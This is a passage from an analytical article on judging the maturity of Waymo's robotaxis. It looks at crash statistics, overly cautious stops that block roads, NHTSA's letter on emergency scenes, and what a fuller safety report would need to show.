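Requests for help would be an ambiguous measure of maturity, because a developer can reduce them by programming its cars to proceed when uncertain. A rise in requests could also reflect an improvement, if the cars had begun to detect hazards they used to miss.

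Breadth of service is easier to observe. By August 2026 Waymo's cars were in 15 metropolitan areas, and within a month it had gone fully driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, according to The Star. Waymo's Franklin Trujillo said that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. If he is right, this is some of the better evidence that the cars can handle unfamiliar places.

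The share of hours in which customers could get a ride, broken down by weather, would be a better measure than a list of cities, which doesn't show how often the service runs. Waymo's cars may have permission to drive in rain, but the company suspends service before some storms.

Permits alone don't prove much about rare events. California requires 50,000 test miles across the intended operating conditions before most companies can offer a driverless service. If a particular failure never occurs in a test of that length, the 3/*n* rule implies only that it probably happens less than once every 17,000 miles, a distance that a robotaxi driving 100 miles a day covers in under six months.

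Breadth also conflicts with the other measures. A company that starts driving in snow will probably have more stops and crashes per mile, even if its software is improving. And a company can end its incidents in freeway construction zones by leaving the freeways, without changing its software.

### The crash record

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 159 crashes serious enough to trigger an airbag over the 96 million miles its cars had driven by June 2025. Its cars had 34, or 79% fewer, according to *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 70% to 85%, assuming that Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right. Experts told the newsletter that Waymo's method is credible.

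By the end of 2025, Waymo put the reductions at 83% for airbag crashes, 82% for crashes with injuries and 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians. The 94% reduction that Trujillo cited in August 2026 is for serious injuries, which are rarer and so harder to measure. The Star doesn't give the number of crashes or miles behind the claim. If human drivers would have had 50 such crashes and Waymo had three, the reduction would be 94%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%. Even 82% would be a large improvement, but the 94% figure doesn't show that Waymo reduces serious injuries much more than it reduces airbag crashes.

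Outsiders have also read the crash reports one by one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
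| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear | 4 |

In half of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The same newsletter had earlier reviewed 45 crashes, and in 24 of them another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo. Most of these crashes involved ordinary traffic and an ordinary human mistake, which supports the first objection to the maturity argument.

The reviews are independent, but they rely on Waymo's own descriptions. Fault is also an imperfect guide, because a driver who rear-ends a car usually gets the blame even if the car had no reason to stop. Understanding AI suggests that phantom braking may have preceded a couple of the rear-end crashes. In one, the Waymo had stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed.

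Comparing companies is even harder. Tesla removes the description of what happened from its federal crash reports, and the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Waymo looks unusually good partly because it discloses more than most companies do.

### How a fleet can be both safe and immature

Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. One rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after more than two minutes, an SUV swerved to pass it and collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

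In March 2026 a passenger in Miami described a similar stop on Reddit. The car reached the edge of its service area, braked hard and blocked a motorway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Other cars had to swerve, but nobody crashed. The Miami stop lasted about 20 times as long as the one in San Francisco but, mostly by luck, added nothing to Waymo's crash record.

Crash figures also capture little of what a car does after a collision. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. Staying still was the wrong response, though it would have been the right one in the 2023 Cruise crash. The crash figures would be the same if the car had rolled off his foot at once.

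A good overall safety record can hide poor handling of surprises. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary situations and five in unusual ones. An automated vehicle that prevented 90% of the ordinary crashes but had twice as many of the unusual ones would have about 20 crashes (9.5 ordinary and 10 unusual). That is about 80% fewer overall, even though the vehicle is twice as dangerous in situations its developers hadn't prepared it for. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may be safer than people in unusual situations too, but an overall crash rate can't show whether they are.

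Crash records leave out the harm that blocked roads cause without a collision, such as when a patient gets worse because a robotaxi held up the ambulance. Fewer crashes are still a benefit, and avoiding a serious injury is worth many minutes of delay. The crash record matters more to a passenger deciding whether to get in, but blocked roads may matter more to a fire chief.

A maturity report must include both stops and missed hazards, because a developer can reduce one by accepting more of the other. If cars meet 500 flooded roads and 500 wet but harmless ones, for example, the report should show how many flooded roads they failed to stop for and how many harmless ones they stopped for.

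| Software | Drives into a flood | Stops for a harmless puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 50 |
| Update A | 60 | 10 |
| Update B | 10 | 40 |

A company that published only its needless stops could present Update A as an 80% improvement, even though the update sends three times as many cars into floods. Update B reduces needless stops by less, but it also sends fewer cars into floods. Waymo's cars have made both errors with water, in San Antonio and perhaps in San Francisco, so a change in either number alone would be hard to interpret.

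### Are emergencies edge cases?

Critics can hardly call a whole system immature because it failed in a freak event, which is partly why the term "edge case" has become contentious. In a letter from Jonathan Morrison dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) rejected the term for emergency scenes. It said automated vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that a system can work as designed and still not be good enough for the road.

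The letter went to all developers of driverless systems, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target. NHTSA promised to meet with the companies by the end of July to hear their solutions. The Next Web describes this as a deadline for fixing the problem, but the letter didn't set one. The agency refers to "multiple instances" without giving a number or a rate, so the letter is evidence that the failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

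Raifman's point about crowds is similar, and both points are compatible with Waymo's claim that its rate of edge cases is falling. If a car drives 100 miles a day and meets an emergency scene once every 2,000 miles, it would meet one every 20 days. A fleet of 4,000 such cars would meet 200 a day, so failures could become more frequent even if the cars handled each scene better. Koopman told Business Insider that with even a hundred cars, a company can no longer ignore events that used to be too rare to matter.

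Morrison and Raifman are right about the word. Fires, roadworks and fireworks displays happen in every large city, and a developer can prepare for them without imagining anything new. It is unknown whether Waymo is right about the trend. The Star counts three Waymo recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Recalls per month nearly tripled, while the fleet had grown more than fivefold since early 2025. But one recall can cover a single incident or dozens, so the number of recalls doesn't show whether the incident rate is falling.

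Measuring maturity would require a count of encounters as well as failures. For each kind of event, such as a fire scene or a lane closure, Waymo would need to publish how many its cars met, how many they handled correctly, how often they stopped needlessly and how often they failed to stop when they should have. It would also need to keep its definitions fixed and report each major software version separately. Otherwise, an apparent improvement could come from a change in how incidents are classified.

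The cars' own logs can't give a full count of encounters, because a car that fails to recognise a fire scene won't log the encounter. Cities could help, because fire departments and road agencies record where and when they close a street, and Waymo knows where its cars were. Matching the two would show how many cars came near each scene, including those that failed to recognise it.

With a large fleet, it wouldn't take long to detect whether an update reduces failures at emergency scenes. If cars fail at 2% of these scenes and an update halves that rate, about 2,400 scenes under each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. A fleet that meets 200 scenes a day would reach 2,400 in 12 days.
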